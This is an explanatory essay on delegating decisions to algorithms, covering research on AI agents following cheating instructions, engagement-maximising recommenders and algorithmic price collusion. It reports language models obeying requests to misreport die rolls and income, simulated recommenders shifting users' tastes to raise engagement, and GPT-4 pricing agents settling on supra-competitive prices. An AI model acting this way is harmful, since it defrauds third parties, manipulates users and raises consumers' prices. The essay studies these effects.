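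The fourth study used a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, so this time they did ask machines for slightly more cheating. Machines followed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

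These differences add up when many people delegate. In the die-rolling study, 55 participants told the machine to cheat fully. If human agents had received those 55 instructions and obeyed 40% of them, they would have carried out 22. A model that obeyed 98% would carry out about 54, so full cheating would more than double without anyone becoming more dishonest.

The human agents in these studies were strangers on the internet with a few cents at stake. An employee with a mortgage and a manager who decides on her promotion may find it harder to refuse, so the gap inside real firms could be smaller. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current models could have quite different rates. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will probably increase as people delegate more, because developers design AI systems to please users. This prediction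 is based on earlier experiments, not on tests of newer models.

Delegating to machines can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where everyone risks losing money unless the group contributes enough. Committing to a plan in advance may help people cooperate when they would otherwise be tempted to leave the contributions to others. The die-rolling task is different because cheating earns people more money from the start and there is nobody to cooperate with.

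### When workers' values get in the way

Workers can also act on their values in ways that stop other people from getting what they want. In August 1944, white transit workers in Philadelphia went on strike because the company was training eight Black employees to drive trams. The strike stopped the city's buses and trams for several days during the war, until the army took over. A pharmacist who refuses to sell contraceptives likewise puts her values ahead of her customers'. Someone who wants the economy to follow consumers' preferences might be glad to replace such workers with machines.

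Even harmless preferences can reduce output. Colonnelli and colleagues note that when people choose jobs for reasons other than pay, they don't always go where they would produce most. In their model of Brazil, however, firms' good social records partly corrected this and raised total output by up to 0.7%. More productive firms are often too small because they hold down wages, and a good record helped them attract skilled workers. Whether workers' values help or hinder consumers therefore depends on the values and on which firms benefit.

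Developers can also build machines that refuse to cheat. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings, placing each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The warnings were a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die roll was dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting it under any circumstances. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of them. The other three models still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. In the tax task, the milder warnings also worked for most models when they came at the end.

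This shows that machines don't inevitably obey, but the warning that worked best is awkward to use because someone has to foresee the particular kind of cheating and add a prohibition to the request of the person who wants to cheat. A developer could instead train a model to refuse, and that one decision would apply to every copy. Refusal could then be more reliable than it is among human staff, but the developer's values would also replace those of thousands of employees who might have disagreed with one another.

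Developers also need customers for such a model. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could choose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a slower problem, using a theoretical model of people choosing which AI acts for them. In this model, an AI that at first makes people cooperate more can make cooperative preferences rarer, until too few people want that kind of AI. Unless a law requires AI models to refuse certain instructions, a firm whose model refuses them can switch to another, probably faster than it could replace its staff.

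## How recommendation systems choose what people see

Television schedulers, newspaper editors and shop assistants used to decide what to show people. On most large websites and apps, firms now leave this to a *recommender system*, software that picks and orders items for each user based on what she and others did before. The user still makes the final choice, but from a list she didn't draw up. This is probably the most common way people delegate choices to algorithms today, so it is a good test of Kulveit and his co-authors' claim that people have delegated only a little.

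### From a catalogue to a screen

Suppose someone opens a video app to learn how to make better coffee. The app may hold millions of videos, too many to assess carefully, so a fast, fairly crude program first picks a few hundred *candidates*. These might come from channels she follows or from the viewing histories of people who watch similar things.

A slower model then predicts how she would respond to each candidate. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet, retweeting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

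The system combines these predictions into one score, often a weighted sum such as

score = *w*₁ × (chance of a like) + *w*₂ × (chance of a comment) + *w*₃ × (expected minutes of viewing).

The operator of a recommendation system decides how much weight each predicted user action gets in the ranking. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Users had no say in that ratio, and a reply doesn't always show approval, since it can be an insult.

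The app then shows the videos roughly in order of score, with some changes to avoid repetition or make room for adverts. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) explains that Netflix uses one algorithm to select and order the rows of its homepage and others to order the titles within each row. Finally, the app records what the viewer does, and the operator uses the records to retrain the model.

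| Step | How the viewer's preferences enter | How the operator's objective enters |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | Channels she follows, past viewing | What the catalogue contains and where the program looks |
| Predict responses | Her behaviour and that of similar people | Which responses to predict |
| Calculate a score | Only through the predictions | The weights |
| Rank and lay out | Any filters she has set | Adverts, promotions and the design of the page |
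| Record behaviour | Clicks, minutes, ratings | What to record |
| Retrain | Through the records | What counts as success |

The records contain responses only to what the system showed, which leaves a large gap. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a short-video platform accidentally collected some of the missing responses. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. In a randomised experiment, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended.

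Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. Those users rarely saw celebrities, so they produced too little data to change the recommendations. The campaign supplied that data, and the system kept recommending similar videos afterwards. In one sense this revealed a preference, though the data could not show whether people still watching at 3 a.m. would rather have been asleep.

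### When minutes are the wrong measure

Viewing time is a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that an algorithm maximises instead of what people want. Suppose the app can show the coffee drinker one of two videos.

| Video | Minutes she would watch | Rating she would give, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two baristas quarrel | 10 | 2 |
| How to grind beans | 6 | 5 |

The quarrel ranks first by minutes watched, but the guide to grinding beans has the higher rating. The guide scores three points more, and she watches it for four minutes less. If the app adds minutes and rating points together, the guide ranks first only when a rating point counts for more than 1 minute and 20 seconds of viewing. Her behaviour doesn't determine how much a rating point should count, so the operator has to choose.

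Ratings aren't a perfect measure either. People may give a worthy documentary five stars and never watch another one. Few viewers rate anything, but operators can record how long every view lasts, so they have far more data on viewing time than on satisfaction.

Minutes watched are an imperfect proxy for what people like. For most videos, people probably do watch longer when they like something more, but a recommender that searches a huge catalogue for the highest scores will also find videos that people watch for longer without liking them more, such as the quarrel. Creators who notice which videos get recommended then have a reason to make more like them.

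Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which Aridor and colleagues describe as proxies for keeping subscribers in the long run. Retention is a better target than viewing time alone because dissatisfied subscribers can cancel. But someone may keep a subscription for one series and regret most of the other evenings she spends watching Netflix.

### How a longer visit can be a worse one

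Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can make its users worse off by maximising engagement, even if it wants only to make them happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In one model, a user sees a stream of items and decides in one of two ways whether to continue. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulses and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise she decides deliberately, allowing for the chance that impulse will keep her there later. After each item, she remains interested with probability *q*. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth *W*.

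She stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each gives her a net benefit of *v* − *W*. She would then like to leave, but impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W*. Therefore

expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the user's expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. The platform can observe how many items she views but not how much she benefits. In the table, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

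| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to resist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The user views ten items when the content stays interesting for longer. She also views ten when it is as hard to resist as she will tolerate. She gets a benefit of 10 in the first case and none in the second, but a platform that only counts items can't distinguish the two. In the second case, she will quit if the platform makes the content any harder to resist, even though its earlier changes all seemed to work.

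Platforms shouldn't necessarily remove everything tempting, because tempting content can also be better. Suppose *v* rises with temptation and equals 2 + 1.8*p*. The user is then best off when *p* is two-thirds. She views seven items and gets a benefit of 9, compared with five items and a benefit of 5 when nothing tempts her. But a platform that maximised the number of items she views would raise *p* to about 0.93, and she would view 18 items for no benefit.

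Real platforms are unlikely to end up exactly there. Most also track whether people come back, which is some evidence of whether those people benefit. On the other hand, the model assumes that users know what the app is worth to them on average and stay away if it makes them worse off, whereas real users may stay out of habit or because their friends are on it. Like the experiments on limiting phone use, the model also assumes that a person's considered judgement is what she really wants.

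### What Netflix viewers would watch without personalisation

Two Netflix executives reported in 2015 that recommendations accounted for about 80% of viewing on the service. Aridor and colleagues still apply that figure to the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026. In 2018 a YouTube executive said that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time there.

These shares include everything people found through recommendations, even what they would have watched anyway. If someone who has waited a year for a new series clicks on it on her homepage, the click counts as a success for the recommender, although she would otherwise have searched for the series. Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts estimated in 2015 that, for a large set of Amazon products, at least three-quarters of the visits that came through recommendations would probably have happened without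 them.

To find out what recommendations cause, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of about two million American Netflix users over 35 days. Each day, a user picks one of roughly 7,000 titles or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits her viewing history, plus a bonus if it appears in a prominent place on her homepage. The chance that she picks title *j* is

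exp(fit*ⱼ* + bonus*ⱼ*) / (1 + Σ exp(fit + bonus)),

where the sum covers every title and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Netflix recommends titles to people who were likely to watch them anyway, which would make recommendations seem to increase viewing more than they do. To address this, the researchers used differences in what the system showed to users with similar histories. These differences arise partly because the system tries out some titles at random. The researchers checked their model against a randomised experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

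The researchers then used the model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones. One of these, *matrix factorisation*, resembles what Netflix used around 2015. It describes each user and title with a short list of numbers learned from past viewing.

| Replacement | Chance that a user watches anything that day | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
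| The most popular titles, for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Removing personalisation would therefore reduce engagement by about 12%, far less than 80%. It would change which titles people choose more than whether they watch at all. The measure of concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so a 42.5% rise is equivalent to spreading viewing evenly over 30% fewer titles.

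All the researchers worked for Netflix, one of them as a contractor, though a company might be expected to prefer a larger estimate of what its technology achieves. The true loss could well be larger, because people would probably trust a worse homepage less. The model also does not remove recommendations altogether, since users shown random titles still have a homepage, a search bar and a row of programmes they have already started.

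Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how likely users are to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to the first group's existing tastes, and 41.9% to that group responding more strongly to the recommendation than other people would. Only 6.8% comes from the effect that a recommendation has on an average user. This suggests that the system mostly finds people who will like a title, and that it could not get just anyone to watch it.

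Viewers benefit considerably from recommendations, which spare them a long search. Spending ten seconds reading about each of 7,000 titles would take more than 19 hours. Aridor and colleagues also found evidence that improving the recommender matches people with titles better, in an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the existing recommender while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing time by 0.37%, the number of different titles people played by 1.2%, and the number of positive ratings they gave by 0.57%. People also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. They seem to have found more titles they enjoyed, though they liked the average title they played no more than the other group did.

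Moderately popular titles gained the most viewers in that experiment. Hits had already reached their audience, and the system still had too little data on obscure titles to predict who would like them.

These viewers have delegated most of the shortlisting to software but still make the final choice. Most of the viewing that starts with a recommendation comes from the first ten titles in each of the first ten rows, so the software has set aside over 98% of the catalogue before the subscriber looks at anything. But television schedulers used to set aside far more, and a subscriber who dislikes the selection can search for something else.

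The shortlist can still affect what studios make, because viewing figures inform decisions about what to commission next. Zielnicki and colleagues show how to estimate how much viewing a title adds, accounting for how prominently Netflix recommended it and what people would otherwise have watched. Without these adjustments, a company could mistake the effect of its own recommendations for its customers' preferences.

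### What people say they want to see

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement-based system selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

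Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other side (by 0.24). In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one.

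The differences in what people wanted were small, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the algorithm's political tweets scored lower than the most recent ones, when they should have scored higher if the algorithm were simply finding what people would choose on reflection.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by how much she had said she wanted to see them, then kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on her opponents were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed with less from people who disagree with them. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half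 of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it is hard to know how far this would hold in practice.

### Whether recommenders change what people want

The best evidence on whether recommendations also shape what people want concerns political opinions on X (formerly Twitter). For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study.

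Among X users who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on their opinions. Neither switch changed which party people supported. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may be easier to change than political identity.

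Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the fact that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who seek out that setting may react differently to the algorithm.

A recommender could change people's preferences without anyone intending it to. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a user's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers **u***ₜ* and an item as another list **x***ₜ*. Her engagement with the item is the dot product **u***ₜ*·**x***ₜ*. A system that plans ahead can increase total engagement by finding items that suit her tastes, or by shifting her tastes towards items that produce more engagement.

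Suppose a user's engagement is 3 with a cookery video and 1 with a gambling video, but a few weeks of watching gambling videos would change these numbers to 1 and 5. A system that considers only the next video will show her cookery. One that maximises engagement over a year will show her gambling videos until her tastes change, because her engagement with each video will then be 5 instead of 3, even though each gambling video is still worth only 1 by her original tastes.

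Carroll and colleagues measure such shifts by comparing engagement under the tastes a user ends up with and under a benchmark they call "safe":

*D* = Σ*ₜ* E[**u***ₜ*·**x***ₜ* − **u***ₜ*ˢᵃᶠᵉ·**x***ₜ*].

If the benchmark is her original tastes, each gambling video she watches after the change adds 5 − 1 = 4. The other benchmark is the tastes she would have developed if the system had made random recommendations. The idea was tested on simulated users.

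| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

In the simulation, a recommender that planned ahead raised engagement but left users with content that was worth nothing by their original tastes. The penalty reversed that loss of value but gave up some engagement. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would raise engagement, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much harmful manipulation real recommenders cause.

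It isn't obvious which preferences a recommendation system should be judged by when its recommendations can change them. Someone who comes to love opera after hearing a few recommendations would not wish the system had kept her tastes as they were. The usual mathematics of AI decisions scores outcomes with a single function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead uses a separate function for each set of preferences a person might have, and the AI's actions can move the person from one set to another. A gambling video might score 1 under someone's old preferences and 5 under her new ones. The framework's definition doesn't specify which score should count, and existing methods for aligning AI with human preferences may reward questionable influence when preferences can change in this way.

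### Surveys, buttons and chronological feeds

Some platforms already ask people what they think of the recommendations they get. YouTube surveys viewers about videos they have watched and trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer. YouTube has published little about how much this changes what people see. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so engagement is still the main target for ranking.

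Users can also press a button to reject a recommendation, with mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This version may have little effect if few people choose it or if the app switches back by itself. In 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users keep their chosen feed instead of returning them to the default.

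The experiments on chronological feeds suggest modest effects. When researchers working with Meta moved people to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election, those people used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. The results from X suggest this is partly because a chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, including those she found through the algorithm. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't undo its earlier influence.

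Streaming services and shops usually have no list of accounts that each user follows, so without profiling they would probably show everyone the same bestsellers. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix users would then watch less, and that more of them would watch the same things.

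## How algorithms stock and price goods

A florist can run out of roses, unlike a streaming service, which can show the same film to everyone who wants it. The florist has to decide how many roses to order before customers arrive, and how much to charge for them. At large retailers, software now makes many of the stocking and pricing decisions that buyers and managers used to make.

### From a forecast to a shelf

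In automated logistics, software forecasts how many people will want each product, chooses how much to order, assigns the goods to warehouses and plans the deliveries. It then uses the resulting sales to make the next forecast.

Each step can affect what people buy. If one kettle is in a warehouse near the customer and a similar one is 500 miles away, the retailer may promise to deliver the nearby kettle tomorrow and the other on Friday. Some people will choose whichever comes sooner, and the retailer will record this as higher demand for the nearby kettle.

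The classic rule for how much to order comes from the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a florist sells bunches of flowers at price *p*, pays *c* for each, and gets a salvage value of *s* for any left over. One more bunch earns *p* − *c* if somebody buys it and loses *c* − *s* if nobody does. Let *F* be the probability that the florist has enough for everyone. It should keep adding bunches until the expected gain from one more equals the expected loss:

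(1 − *F*)(*p* − *c*) = *F*(*c* − *s*), so *F* = (*p* − *c*)/(*p* − *s*).

In the table, demand for each flower is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 80.

| | Roses | Tulips |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £10 | £10 |
| Salvage value | £2 | £2 |
| Cost to the florist | £6 | £3 |
| Probability of having enough (*F*) | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Bunches ordered | 40 | 70 |
| Share of demand that goes unmet, on average | 25% | 2% |

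Customers want roses as much as tulips and pay the same for them, but a quarter of the demand for roses goes unmet because the stock depends on margins as well as on what customers want. Stocking fewer roses is partly sensible, because if they take more land and labour to grow, throwing one away wastes more. But the tulips might cost only £3 because the florist pressed a small grower to accept a low price, and the rule would still stock just as many of them.

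The rule also counts only what customers pay, which can be much less than the flowers are worth to them. If the disappointed customers would have paid £14 for roses on average, taking their interests fully into account would mean using (14 − 6)/(14 − 2), or two-thirds, and ordering about 53 bunches. A self-interested florist following the rule would order the same number if it expected to lose £4 of future business each time it disappointed a customer.

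### Demand that nobody records

To use the rule, a retailer must know the demand for a product, but its records show only sales, which are the smaller of demand and stock. If 60 people each want a bunch of roses and a flower shop has 40 bunches, the shop records 40 sales.

A careless forecast can make this worse. Suppose the florist always orders its average past sales. With 40 bunches of roses in stock each day, it sells about 30 on average, because it sells fewer on quiet days and can't sell more than 40 on busy ones. It then orders 30 and sells about 25, orders 25 and sells about 21, and so on. Demand for roses seems to be falling, though customers want as many as before. Some customers who find the roses sold out buy tulips instead, which makes tulips look more popular than they are.

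Online retailers can recover some of the missing demand, because people look at products they can't buy. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe the correction they used at Amazon:

estimated demand = sales while in stock + conversion rate × page views while out of stock.

The conversion rate is the fraction of views that lead to a sale. If a product gets 50 sales from 1,000 views while in stock, its rate is 5%, so another 400 views while it is out of stock count as 20 more units of demand. This estimate is much better than assuming no demand, but it counts someone who checks the page every day for a week seven times. It also can't measure demand for products Amazon has never listed, because they have no page to view.

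### Software that learns how much to order

The simplest newsvendor rule covers one period at a time, but a real retailer has several orders on the way at once, and some arrive late. Madeka and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose order quantities directly. They replayed two years of weekly records from 80,000 products, calculated how much money different orders would have made, and adjusted the network so that its orders would make more.

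The replay assumes that orders don't affect what people want. That is reasonable for nappies over a few months, but less so for a new snack that people discover by seeing it on sale.

In a test on later data, the network earned 79% of what it could have earned with perfect foresight, compared with 65% for a newsvendor rule and 74% for a version of that rule with a better allowance for delivery times. The researchers then ran a real trial with 10,000 products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning each product to the network or to Amazon's existing newsvendor system. The network cut stock by about 12%, give or take six percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. The revenue figures don't measure whether more customers had to settle for a substitute.

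Amazon's researchers have since extended the method to suppliers who deliver only part of an order and to products that compete for warehouse space. Alibaba has put a similar system, *DeepStock* (2026), into full-scale use on its Chinese shopping site Tmall, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Columbia Business School reports an estimated $50 million reduction in stock. The annual saving of about $1.8 million covers only the cost of financing those goods.

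DeepStock's designers built the traditional idea of topping stock up to a target level into their software, because software that learned everything from scratch was hard to tune and could produce orders that people found difficult to interpret. With this idea built in, one learning method needed seven tuning attempts, instead of 32, to beat a strong alternative.

### When buyers overrule the software

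Most retailers still let their staff change what the software recommends. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with a car parts retailer to test whether this helps. They found that the staff's changes reduced profit by nearly 6% overall. The changes raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it on mature and declining ones.

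When a brake pad has been on sale for years, software can use its sales history better than a person can. But a merchant may have heard about a new part from mechanics before many people have bought it. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that merchants could choose which products to carry and leave the software to divide the stock among stores.

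The experiment measured profit, which can differ from how well the company serves its customers. A merchant who stocks a rare part for owners of old cars may lose the company money but still give those customers what they want.

### How pricing software learns not to compete

Retailers usually lose a sale when they fail to stock what people want, so their interests overlap with those of their customers. Their interests conflict more over prices, because every extra pound the seller receives comes from the buyer. The option of going to a cheaper shop normally protects the buyer.

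Sellers can weaken that protection without talking to each other, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Fast pricing software can make such cuts pointless, because rivals respond before the cut has earned much. Suppose two petrol stations each make €1,000 a day when both charge a high price and €600 when both charge a low one, and a station that undercuts the other makes €1,500. If the rival takes a week to respond, undercutting earns an extra €3,500, and a price war would have to last almost nine days to cancel the gain. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is about €21, and a price war of 75 minutes is enough to cancel it.

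Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would discover this by itself. They simulated markets in which each firm used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices that all the firms charged recently. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

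new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round).

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

The pricing programs learned to charge somewhat less than a monopolist would, but far more than expected under competition. When one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. They were not programmed to do this and could communicate only through prices. With three or four firms, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level.

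The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, though prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its price every hour would need over 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about real shops.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these price records to study the software's effects. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to rivals. About a fifth of the stations changed in at least two such ways within four weeks.

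A gas station might buy pricing software because it already expects higher profits. The researchers therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand, which probably reflects a decision at headquarters, to predict whether a station would adopt. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, reports an estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Where two or three stations competed and all adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than where none did.

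Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitors, or in these small markets when only some stations adopted the software. If the software had raised margins just by predicting better how much drivers would pay, it should have raised them at isolated stations too. Once every station in a market had adopted it, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, although the researchers had to infer which stations used it and had no direct evidence of wrongdoing.

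The cost to each driver is small. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise in its margin adds about €1.60 to the price of a 50-litre tank. But drivers can't easily avoid the increase when every station nearby has the software, and it may be legal. Clark and Ershov point out that competition law focuses on communication between firms, and these stations may not be communicating.

### Language models as price setters

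Language models don't need years of practice at setting prices, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Both had access to past prices, but neither was told that its rival was a machine. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

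The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. When the instructions stressed profit, prices came close to the monopoly level and sometimes exceeded it. When they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The models often wrote about avoiding price wars in their notes. To check whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the model then set higher prices.

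In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the wording that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Prices were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but profits were only about 43% of the way.

However, firms may not want the instructions that keep prices high. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing firms different versions of the instructions, the firm whose model was more inclined to undercut made more money. Each firm therefore has a reason to abandon the high-price instructions, if it learns that undercutting earns more.

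The way a firm uses the model also matters, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their simulations, firms sold identical products and the cheapest got all the customers. Models that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that received only a summary and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Most of the older learning programs they tested also ended up at the competitive price, so high prices are not inevitable. But a regulator who read only a firm's instructions to its model could easily miss that the way the firm uses it keeps prices high.

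### RealPage and the rent

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants began suing in 2022, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and keep rents high. RealPage's software differs from software that learns from public prices, because the landlords supplied private data to the same company.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that American buildings using pricing software raised rents more in good times, and cut them more in bad times, than buildings without it. This suggests that the software tracked what tenants would pay. But they also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat.

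In May 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using landlords' confidential data to help competitors set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Under the terms announced in 2025, RealPage can still train its models on private data that is at least a year old.

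On 15 October another judge gave final approval to settlements in which 41 property companies will pay tenants $359.9 million. The companies also deny wrongdoing, and according to the settlement website run by Angeion Group, the court has not decided who is right. If five million tenants claimed, each would get about $72 before legal fees. The settlements do not cover RealPage, and the tenants' case against it continues, according to *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* on the Swedish business site Realtid.

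New York has gone further than these settlements and, since December 2025, has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law in force since January 2026 covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also bans pressuring others to accept the algorithm's prices.

### A different price for each customer

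Shops can also use software to charge each customer a different price, based on what it predicts they will pay. This doesn't always harm buyers. Suppose a product costs £4 to supply, and one customer would pay up to £12 for it and another up to £6. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at £12, and the second customer goes without. With personal prices, it can sell to both.

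Now suppose the two customers would pay up to £9 and £7. The seller's best single price is £7, and both buy. Personal prices bring in no new customers, but the customer willing to pay £9 is charged up to £2 more for the same thing.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra studied personalised pricing in an experiment with ZipRecruiter, a site that charges employers to advertise jobs. They reported in 2023 that it would raise profit by 19% over the best single price. Customers as a group would be worse off, but over 60% of them would benefit from lower prices.

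Personalized prices also make purchases worse evidence of what people want. A shopper who knows that eagerness raises her price has a reason to hide her interest, perhaps by leaving things in her basket for a few days or using someone else's account. Prices also carry less information about what a product is worth when each person sees a different one.

Customers can't easily tell when this is happening. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers checking the same groceries on Instacart at the same time saw prices that differed by up to 23%. Instacart said the differences came from random tests and didn't depend on personal data, and it ended the tests that month. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted AI pricing tools, but Delta has denied using personal data to set individual fares.

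Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring disclosure. Since 2022 the European Union has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. New York's law took effect in November 2025, after a judge rejected a challenge from retailers. With some exceptions, sellers must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more than others, which is probably what they most want to know. A rule that made sellers show the average price alongside the customer's own would be more useful.

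### When profit depends on pleasing the customer

Every system in this section is meant to increase the seller's profit, as the employees it replaced were supposed to do. Automated stock control follows consumers' preferences more closely than those employees did when it identifies hidden demand or avoids waste, because the retailer earns more by stocking the right goods. It favours the seller's aims when a high margin or the need to fill warehouse space outweighs how much people want a product.

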